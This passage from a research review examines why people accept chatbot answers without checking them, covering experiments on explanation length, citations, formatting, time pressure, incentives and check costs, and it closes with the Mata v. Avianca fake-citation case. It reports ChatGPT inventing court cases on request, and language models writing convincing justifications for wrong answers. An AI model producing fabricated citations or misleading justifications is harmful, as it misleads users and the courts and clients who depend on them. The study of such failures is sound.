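If the chatbot had told her that the landlord had 30 days, its answer would have looked just as authoritative, but its arguments would have gone against her. An experiment could separate the two biases by comparing welcome and unwelcome answers. If polish works mainly through authority, it should make people more likely to accept both kinds. If it works mainly by supplying arguments, it should increase acceptance of welcome answers more. The main experiments on length, explanations and citations compare versions of an answer without analysing participants' prior beliefs, so they can't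 show which bias was responsible.

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a chatbot's answers were to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and the questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

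The calibration gap is the difference between how confident a model is in an answer and how confident people are in it after reading it. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing how far each kind of confidence was from actual accuracy. They sorted the confidence ratings into bands and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of ratings in the band × |average confidence − share correct|)

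For example, a reader might rate 60 of 100 answers at 90% and the other 40 at 50%. If 36 of the first 60 are right (60%) and 20 of the other 40 are right (50%), the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The researchers calculated the same error for the model's confidence, and the gap was the difference between the two.

People's errors were much larger than the models' for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's was higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who claimed more knowledge of a topic did no better.

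A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words on how sure the model was. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, their confidence was higher for the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons. The data favoured no real difference by about four to one.

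Comparing short explanations with long ones is a better test of the effect of length than comparing no reasons with a short explanation, because adding reasons changes more than length. Steyvers and colleagues think participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. People also use this cue outside AI advice. In research they cite, people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same.

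Most of these participants knew too little to catch the errors by themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The trivia participants were told not to look anything up. A reader with expert knowledge or a search engine might do better with a long explanation, because it contains more claims to check.

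Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether an answer's length affects how well people catch errors in it. They gave 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the reasoning but made the conclusion wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. These are the estimated chances that they judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

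| Length of answer | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants caught wrong answers about twice as often at medium length as at short length. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers but not enough to overwhelm them. The evidence for this is weak because the intervals are wide and overlap. There were also only two or three wrong answers at each length, seven in all, so one unusually obvious error could account for much of the difference. The researchers also sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one at several lengths, so the questions differed along with the length.

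The longest answer in this experiment had only 150 words, and the median was 70. A medium-length answer here was about as long as PaLM2's "long" explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, so "long" meant different things in the two studies. Participants did no worse with long answers than with short ones. The planted errors were also unusual in that the reasoning contradicted the conclusion. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a chatbot is wrong, its reasoning usually supports the wrong conclusion, and careful reading alone might not expose that kind of error.

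Longer explanations therefore probably make non-experts more confident without making them better judges. It is much less clear that any particular length helps people catch mistakes.

### Explanations

A language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, even though an explanation should make errors easier to find by letting the reader test each step. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and received an explanation every time. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a model has given an answer, it generates text that makes that answer look likely, much as people tend to overrate an option after choosing it.

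They used these answers in an experiment with 308 people. The questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, had two possible answers, and fewer than half of people in a pilot got each one right. Before answering, participants saw answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, half of which were wrong. Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The first two rows show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and the last shows how often they said they would ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong.

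| | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Would ask a follow-up, Theta wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations without links raised the follow rate by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, but they also accepted more wrong answers and were more confident in them. The fall in follow-up questions may matter most outside the laboratory, where a follow-up might have uncovered the error. In their review of such studies, Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

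Given only a bare answer, participants followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They were also more confident in the wrong answers and spent less time on them. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible to participants. Confirmation bias predicts this, but as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, some participants would probably have made the same mistakes without the advice.

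In three of the 12 wrong answers, ChatGPT's explanation contradicted itself, so participants could have caught the error by comparing the answer with the explanation. One claim was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier in other ways.

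People may also mistake an explanation for a record of how the system reached its answer. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them saw its responses in roughly this way. Some pointed to its step-by-step working on maths problems. Three firmly disagreed, one of whom said that ChatGPT was trained to give "answers that look like an explanation". Readers who think they are seeing the system's actual working have more reason to trust it than readers who see a justification the system could have written for either answer.

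*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that AI-written support can have a similar effect even when it is meant to help people check an AI's answers. Participants judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct, using either a PDF, automatically retrieved passages, or support written by a language model. Those who used the model's support accepted more answers and trusted the AI that wrote the answers more.

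### Links and citations

The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the best evidence that sources can help. Without an explanation, links raised the follow rate by 6.2 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10.0 points when Theta was wrong. With an explanation, the rise was 1.7 points and the fall was 5.9. Participants accepted the fewest errors when they saw links without an explanation.

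They would not necessarily produce the most correct answers, however. Theta was right only half the time. If a system were right 90% of the time and people followed it at the same rates, people would be right 74% of the time with both an explanation and links, 72% with only an explanation, and 69% with only links. Links alone and links with an explanation would lead to equal accuracy if the system were right about 57% of the time. When a system is more accurate, rejecting its advice leads to more errors, though people would probably also follow it more readily.

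Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and participants opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those without links. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the 13-point difference between those who clicked and those who ignored the links may not all be due to the sources. Clicking was not a reliable safeguard either, since those who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

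The links in this experiment were also better than many that chatbots have provided. They all led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral tested what happens when some links are bad. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine search queries on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One group saw the text without links and another saw it with them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

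Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points, both small but statistically significant effects. For each participant who saw links, the researchers randomly chose three of the seven answers and replaced one link in each. They used a broken link for five of the seven queries and an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower when an answer had a bad link, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough that a fall of much more than 0.05 points is unlikely.

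Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. The experiment supports this for an answer with one bad link, but it did not test an answer whose sources were all invented. It also measured trust, and participants did not have to decide whether an answer was right. A reader might rate an answer slightly higher because it has links and still reject it after opening one.

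Few participants seem to have opened many links, which would explain why the bad ones made so little difference. People with links made about 0.33 more clicks per answer than people without them, or about one link for every three answers even if every extra click was on a link. They also spent about six seconds longer on each answer, which is hardly enough time to read a source. An unopened link can still act as a sign of authority, and it does so equally well if the page doesn't exist.

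The label "AI" did not have the same effect. Another group saw the same text as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not produced it. They trusted it slightly more than people who knew it came from AI, by 0.04 points, although this difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test. They were also more willing to share it. So knowing that AI had written the text did not make people in this experiment defer to it.

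Chatbots can also invoke authority without a link. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The user learns that a notice supposedly exists but can't inspect it. Biswas and Lin studied two collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity, and examined 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and that the user had replied to. In 31.9% of these answers, the chatbot invoked research, experts, reports or some other outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a web address.

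Both figures need adjusting. When a person checked a sample of the answers that the search had flagged, only 67% invoked an authority, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, though the search may also have missed some. The 1.33% is probably too low as a measure of what users saw, because saved conversations often lose their links. For example, only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, a search engine that shows its sources, contained a web address. The conversations also date from 2025 or earlier, and chatbots now search the web more often. The safer conclusion is that, in these records, answers that mentioned a source were hardly more likely than others to include one the user could open.

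Biswas and Lin found that users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of all cases, and did each more often when the chatbot had invoked an authority. This is the opposite of what we would expect if invoking authority discouraged checking, but it doesn't show that such language makes people more careful. A chatbot may mention experts mainly on contested subjects, where users are more likely to argue anyway. The records also don't show which users accepted an answer without replying, or checked it on another website.

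### Headings, bullet points and bold text

The evidence that people prefer headings, lists and bold text comes from votes, and Zhang's controlled experiment tested only AI judges. The claim that this formatting leads people to accept more wrong answers is an inference from those preferences and from research on other features.

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people use AI advice, none of which varied headings, bullet points or bold text. A few used highlighting, but only to mark uncertain passages. Other experiments removed differences in layout to study something else. Kim and colleagues, for example, told ChatGPT to write a single paragraph because its first answers varied greatly in their use of lists and paragraphs. The effects they found therefore don't depend on elaborate formatting, but they also don't show what formatting would add.

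The inference could be wrong, because layout can also make errors easier to see. A reader who knows that a claim is false may spot it faster in a bulleted list, where each claim stands alone, than in the middle of a paragraph. Headings can show that an answer has left out a topic. Bold text could lead the reader to notice and question a wrong conclusion, or to skip the reasons around it.

In real conversations, people question finished-looking work less, though the data don't explain why. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its Claude models to analyse 9,830 conversations from one week on Claude.ai. In 1,209 of them, Claude had produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an app. Users gave fuller instructions in these conversations than in the others. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But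 they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. It also suggests that factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a website's look, or that users may test the result elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, which the conversation would not record. People who explain more at the start may also have less missing context to point out later.

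Shorter conversations probably don't explain this. Users who went back and forth with Claude to refine its work were generally far more likely to question its reasoning, and users did more of this refining when Claude produced an artifact. But an artifact differs from an ordinary answer in purpose as well as appearance, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of headings or bold text.

A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of formatting directly. Researchers would show participants the same right and wrong answers, randomly presented either as plain paragraphs or with headings, bullet points and bold text, and report the follow rate for right and wrong answers in each format. The wording would have to be identical, because a chatbot asked for a list usually changes the content too. Formatting would be misleading readers if it raised the follow rate more for wrong answers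 than for right ones, and helping them if it did the opposite. Asking participants for their own answer first could also show whether formatting changes their minds or mainly makes them surer of what they already believed.

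## When people check an answer and when they skip it

Checking an answer takes time, and most of the answers people check turn out to be right. Someone who uses a chatbot's answer without checking it may therefore be making a sensible choice rather than showing automation bias. Whether the choice is sensible depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely a check is to catch a mistake, how much harm a mistake would do and how much work the check takes.

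### What a check is worth

On average, a check is worth making when:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > verification cost

Verification cost is the time, effort or money that a check takes. Suppose a small firm asks a chatbot about import duties, and each uncaught mistake costs the firm £2,000. An employee who looks up the official tariff catches 90% of mistakes, and each look-up takes £30 of working time. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × £2,000 = £90, three times what it costs. If the firm switches to a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves only £18, so the firm loses an average of £12 on each one. A check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.7%.

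The table shows what happens over 500 answers if the firm follows the formula.

| Error rate | Wrong answers | Best policy | Wrong answers the firm acts on | Cost of checks and mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | Check everything | 2.5 | £20,000 |
| 1% | 5 | Check nothing | 5 | £10,000 |

The better chatbot halves the firm's costs, but the firm now acts on twice as many wrong answers because nobody checks for them. Checking all 500 answers would have cost £15,000 and saved £9,000. Someone who later examined the five mistakes might still call the employees careless, since a look-up would probably have caught each one.

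The firm could do even better if its employees knew which answers were risky. Suppose four of the five mistakes are among 50 answers about unusual goods. Checking one of those 50 is worth £144, while checking one of the other 450 is worth £4. Checking only the 50 would cost £1,500 and save £7,200 on average.

### Where people misjudge the gain

Most people know none of these quantities, so they have to guess. A short run of good answers is weak evidence about the chance of error. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time will give 20 right answers in a row 36% of the time. A person would have to check about 300 answers in a row, and find them all right, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. An average error rate can also mislead, because a chatbot that is nearly always right about common goods may often be wrong about rare ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to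 err towards trust.

Employees will find it hard to learn the average loss from experience if most mistakes are harmless. Suppose 19 mistakes in 20 cost nothing and the other costs £40,000. The average loss is still £2,000 per mistake, but an employee who has seen five mistakes has a 77% chance of having seen only harmless ones, and may conclude that mistakes don't matter.

People can also overestimate how much a check will catch. A second website may have copied the same mistake, and asking the chatbot whether it is sure adds no independent evidence.

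The effort of checking probably doesn't explain the West Midlands Police error, since anyone could have looked up West Ham's past fixtures in a minute or two. It seems more likely that nobody thought to check the match. If so, the formula doesn't apply, because it describes how people decide whether to check.

Even someone who estimates every quantity correctly may skip a worthwhile check if the loss falls on someone else. Suppose the employee works for a consultancy that would bear 10% of the cost of a mistake and its client the rest. At an error rate of 5%, a check is worth £90 to the two together but only £9 to the consultancy, which pays the £30 for the check. Over 500 answers, the consultancy saves £15,000 by not checking, but mistakes that checks would have caught cost it £4,500 and its clients £40,500. Similarly, a lawyer with a filing deadline has to do the checking, but the client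 may lose the case. Fines and professional discipline shift some of the loss back to the person who could have prevented it.

### Making a check easier

Psychologists and economists had long held that people weigh mental effort against its benefits. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues applied this idea to AI advice. They argued that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, so people should accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or more rewarding.

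They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

When participants saw only the suggestion, they followed wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in the small mazes, which were easy to solve. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium-sized mazes too, but the data did not support this.

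The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants had to trace it on the maze themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. No participant who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

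These results help explain why the chatbot explanations that Kim and colleagues tested instead led people to accept more wrong answers. People can confirm that a route is right by following it to the exit and seeing that it crosses no walls, but to check a paragraph about the population of Brazil, they have to look up its figures elsewhere. The simulated AI's wrong routes also always contained a visible flaw, whereas a chatbot can give a consistent argument for a false claim.

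A later experiment made errors harder to correct. In *Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, an AI extracted figures from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and 2,784 people checked them against the original tables. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Some also had to type in the correct value for each figure they flagged, and this group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

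Participants had to do the extra typing only after deciding that a figure was wrong, so it did not make checking the table harder. Some may have noticed errors and let them pass, while others may have looked less carefully because finding an error would bring them more work. Both responses are consistent with people avoiding extra work, but the choice to accept or flag a figure doesn't show which occurred. In many workplaces, approving an AI's draft also takes one click, while rejecting it requires filling in a form.

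### Time limits

People often blame a missed error on being too busy. That can mean facing a deadline, having too much to think about at once, or doing the same dull task for hours, and these don't all have the same effect.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and tested a time limit in the second. In the first, people who consulted a chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot raised confidence by 11.7 percentage points, and people's confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. The second experiment used the same puzzles with 485 new participants. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no limit. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one puzzle, chosen at random, which they had to solve alone.

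| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved the puzzles with a chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit lowered accuracy by 13 to 14 points whether or not a chatbot was available, but participants followed wrong advice about as often as without the limit. They followed correct advice less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time before entering an answer. The difference between the limit's effects on correct and wrong advice could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

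When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny (*p* = 0.044). The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.03 to 9.88. Most of the change was among people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer. The share who rejected it and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points, while the share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about eight. The time limit therefore seems to have done more to keep people from finding the right answer than to make them accept the wrong one.

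The time limit may also have given people a better reason to use the chatbot. With 30 seconds per puzzle, participants who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who used it once or never solved 34.0%. At those rates, frequent users would do better overall if the chatbot were right more than about 37% of the time. Without a time limit, it would have to be right more than about 52% of the time, because people who worked alone did much better. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

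Time limits can affect experts differently. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied more on the AI's figures when they had ten seconds per image. They were estimating a percentage, so they could move partway towards the advice, whereas a puzzle-solver has to accept or reject it.

### Mental load

None of these experiments recorded whether people checked the advice. Someone who adopts a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle may have checked the arithmetic and missed the mistake. An experiment on electronic prescribing came closer to measuring whether people checked, because its software logged every drug reference they opened.

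Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for them. For some patients, the software correctly flagged this drug. For others, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. For the rest, the alerts were switched off. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference built into the software.

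Students followed 64.3% of the false alarms and left out a safe drug that the patient needed. Without alerts, they left out such drugs in 7.4% of cases.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, then analysed the logs. Of the nine cases, they left out the three in which the software had interrupted students reading the reference. The table covers the other six.

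| | Alerts off | Correct alert | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the danger after opening it | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the danger without opening it | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Missed the danger overall | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |

Students opened the relevant reference about as often after a correct alert as with the alerts switched off. When the alerts were on but none appeared for the dangerous drug, students opened the reference a third as often. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the drug was safe, even though the reference was easy to open and the researchers had told them to use it.

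Less checking explains only part of the harm. Students missed 77% of the dangers with faulty alerts and 47% with the alerts off. If students with faulty alerts had opened the reference 47.1% of the time and otherwise done as well as they did, they would have missed about 65%. By this rough calculation, the drop in checking accounts for about 12 of the 30 extra percentage points. Students with faulty alerts also missed more dangers after opening the right page. The researchers compare this with "looking-but-not-seeing" in earlier studies, in which people look at something without noticing it because their attention is elsewhere.

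A check may therefore be worth much less than people assume. When the alerts were faulty, students caught 54% of the dangers if they opened the reference and 17% if they didn't, a difference of 37 points. If a look-up in the import-duty example raised the chance of catching a mistake by 37 points instead of 90, it would be worth £37 at an error rate of 5%, barely more than it cost. The benefit of checking may be even smaller, because the students who opened the reference may already have been more careful.

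The experiment also varied the mental load. Simple cases listed three drugs, while complex ones listed eight, along with more symptoms, test results and other details. Students found the complex cases more demanding, but they were no more likely to miss the danger, obey the false alarm or leave the relevant reference unopened. Interruptions made no significant difference to errors either. In another analysis of the same experiment, students who missed dangers experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them, which suggests they were putting in less effort rather than being overloaded.

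Students did read the references more hurriedly in complex cases. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that students who used the references spent 33.6% of their time in them on simple cases and 19.5% on complex ones. Multiplying those shares by the median time for each kind of case gives about 55 and 63 seconds. Complex cases had eight drugs to consider instead of three, so reading time fell from roughly 18 seconds per drug to 8.

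These results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, watching the gauges meant neglecting the moving target. The medical students could deal with one drug at a time, and they spent about twice as long on the complex cases. Having more to do may matter less when people can slow down.

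### Monotonous review and rare errors

Long, repetitive review, such as checking AI-written invoices all day, could wear people down even when each item is easy and there is no deadline, but these experiments were too short to test that. The maze studies usually took about 20 minutes, and Shaw and Nave gave each person seven puzzles. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which web pages people opened as they answered only six questions with a chatbot's help. As the session went on, participants became less likely to message the chatbot, which the researchers attribute to fatigue, but no less likely to check other sources.

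The effect of rare errors is also largely untested. The formula predicts that people will check less as errors become rarer, as does the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey described. But the advice was wrong half the time in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Yazan and colleagues, and about a fifth of the time in the mazes.

*Bias in the Loop* tested whether an early run of correct answers makes people less careful. Some participants saw only correct AI figures in the first three tables, while others saw errors in all three. This difference had no meaningful effect on later performance. But three tables are little evidence of an AI's accuracy, and a user who has had hundreds of correct answers might behave differently.

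### Pay and feedback

If people skip checks because the effort isn't worth it to them, paying them for correct answers should make them check more. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of their 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

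| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often and followed slightly more of the right advice. So they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of the chatbot. They still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers.

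Participants given a bonus and feedback also solved far more puzzles by themselves, so their improvement looks less like a reduction in overreliance. When the chatbot was wrong, they did 18.7 points worse than when they had no chatbot, compared with a drop of 11.7 points for participants without a bonus or feedback. They solved 63.3% of all puzzles with a chatbot available, about the same as the 64.2% they solved without one. The chatbot was right only half the time, so it gave little overall help to people who were already trying hard. These comparisons are fairly rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without a chatbot.

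The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may have mattered more, because it showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong. Few people get such feedback in ordinary life. An employee who relies on a wrong figure for an import duty may not learn of the mistake for months, if at all.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether higher pay reduces overreliance when people get no feedback. The 114 participants solved large mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The highlighted route reduced overreliance more than twice as much as the bonus did, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. In *Bias in the Loop*, by contrast, a bonus for high accuracy made no meaningful difference. One possible reason is that the maze participants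 worked at both rates and could easily compare them. The participants in *Bias in the Loop*, who reviewed emissions figures, may also have doubted that one more careful look would decide whether they earned the bonus.

### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Their 199 participants saw a chatbot's answers to six factual questions. Three answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot for more, click a button that opened a web search, or use any other source they liked. A browser extension they had agreed to install recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two participants consulted sources other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some but not all.

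The formula predicts this pattern if people weigh up each check but can't tell which answers are risky. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time should check every import duty, and someone who thinks it is wrong 1% of the time should check none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside sources and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, which is not an independent check.

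Participants were more likely to check ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, so their sense of which answers might be wrong was of little use. They also rejected right answers more often when they thought the question was hard.

Opening more ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which published sources conflict, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The answer was Colombia, but the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, appears above Colombia in a Wikipedia list, so someone who looked it up could easily find support for the mistake. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate on average, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers this way instead. However, individual participants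 were no more accurate on questions where they used more of these tools than usual, so the difference may lie in the people who use them.

Recruitment may have affected how much checking the study found. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew the researchers were recording their visits, so they may have checked more than people who aren't being watched.

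The experiment also tested whether the chatbot's manner mattered. Half the participants used a neutral version, and half used one that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional language. Warmth did not change how often people checked, but participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (*p* = 0.03). The evidence is fairly weak, because warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on overall agreement with the chatbot's answers. Only seven participants mentioned its warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four saw it as a drawback. If the effect is real, an answer's style can influence what people accept even when they check as much as before. In real conversations with Claude, users checked facts slightly less often when Claude produced a finished-looking document.

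In several other studies, people's attitudes to AI predicted whether they caught errors. Some participants in *Bias in the Loop* completed a survey about AI and automation a week before they reviewed the emissions figures. Their attitudes predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including demographic factors such as age. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. The Lancaster experiment on real and synthetic faces also linked a positive view of AI to being misled by it.

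Whether scepticism helps depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out because the chatbot was right half the time. If it had been right nearly always, the people who trusted it would probably have done better overall.

Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. In the pooled data, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about half the odds of following a wrong answer instead of rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Higher scores on a short intelligence test predicted rejecting wrong answers even more strongly, while greater trust in AI predicted following them. In the first experiment, though, the main difference was that people with a higher need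 for cognition consulted the chatbot less often. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers.

Knowledge of the subject helps only if it covers the point in question. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues resisted wrong suggestions best, but the participants in Yazan's experiment who felt most familiar with a topic agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers. These answers were popular misconceptions, such as that Asian elephants, rather than bottlenose dolphins, were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. People who knew a little about the topic had probably heard the misconception before, so the chatbot's mistake confirmed what they already believed. Participants who knew more about how chatbots work did not check more often, but they gave more correct answers when the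 chatbot was wrong.

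## Unchecked AI citations in court filings and research papers

A citation is one of the easiest parts of an AI answer to check, because anyone can search for the court decision or research paper it names. Lawyers and researchers sign what they write, so they can lose money or their reputation over a false citation. Many still submit hallucinated citations, which are model-written references to sources that don't exist or don't support the claim.

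### The missed checks in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) draws on the lawyers' sworn testimony and a record of their AI prompts to describe what they did next.

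Steven Schwartz wrote the response. He had about 30 years' experience, but his practice was in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He therefore tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and its answer cited no cases. When he told it to "provide case law in support" and to "show me more cases", it produced made-up cases.

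Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He searched for the full text of one invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he searched before the first filing or a later one. Castel found that, either way, he then submitted the case to the court without mentioning that he couldn't find it.

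Peter LoDuca, Schwartz's colleague of more than 25 years, signed the response because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but testified that he thought ChatGPT must have found the cases somewhere and that they might be unpublished.

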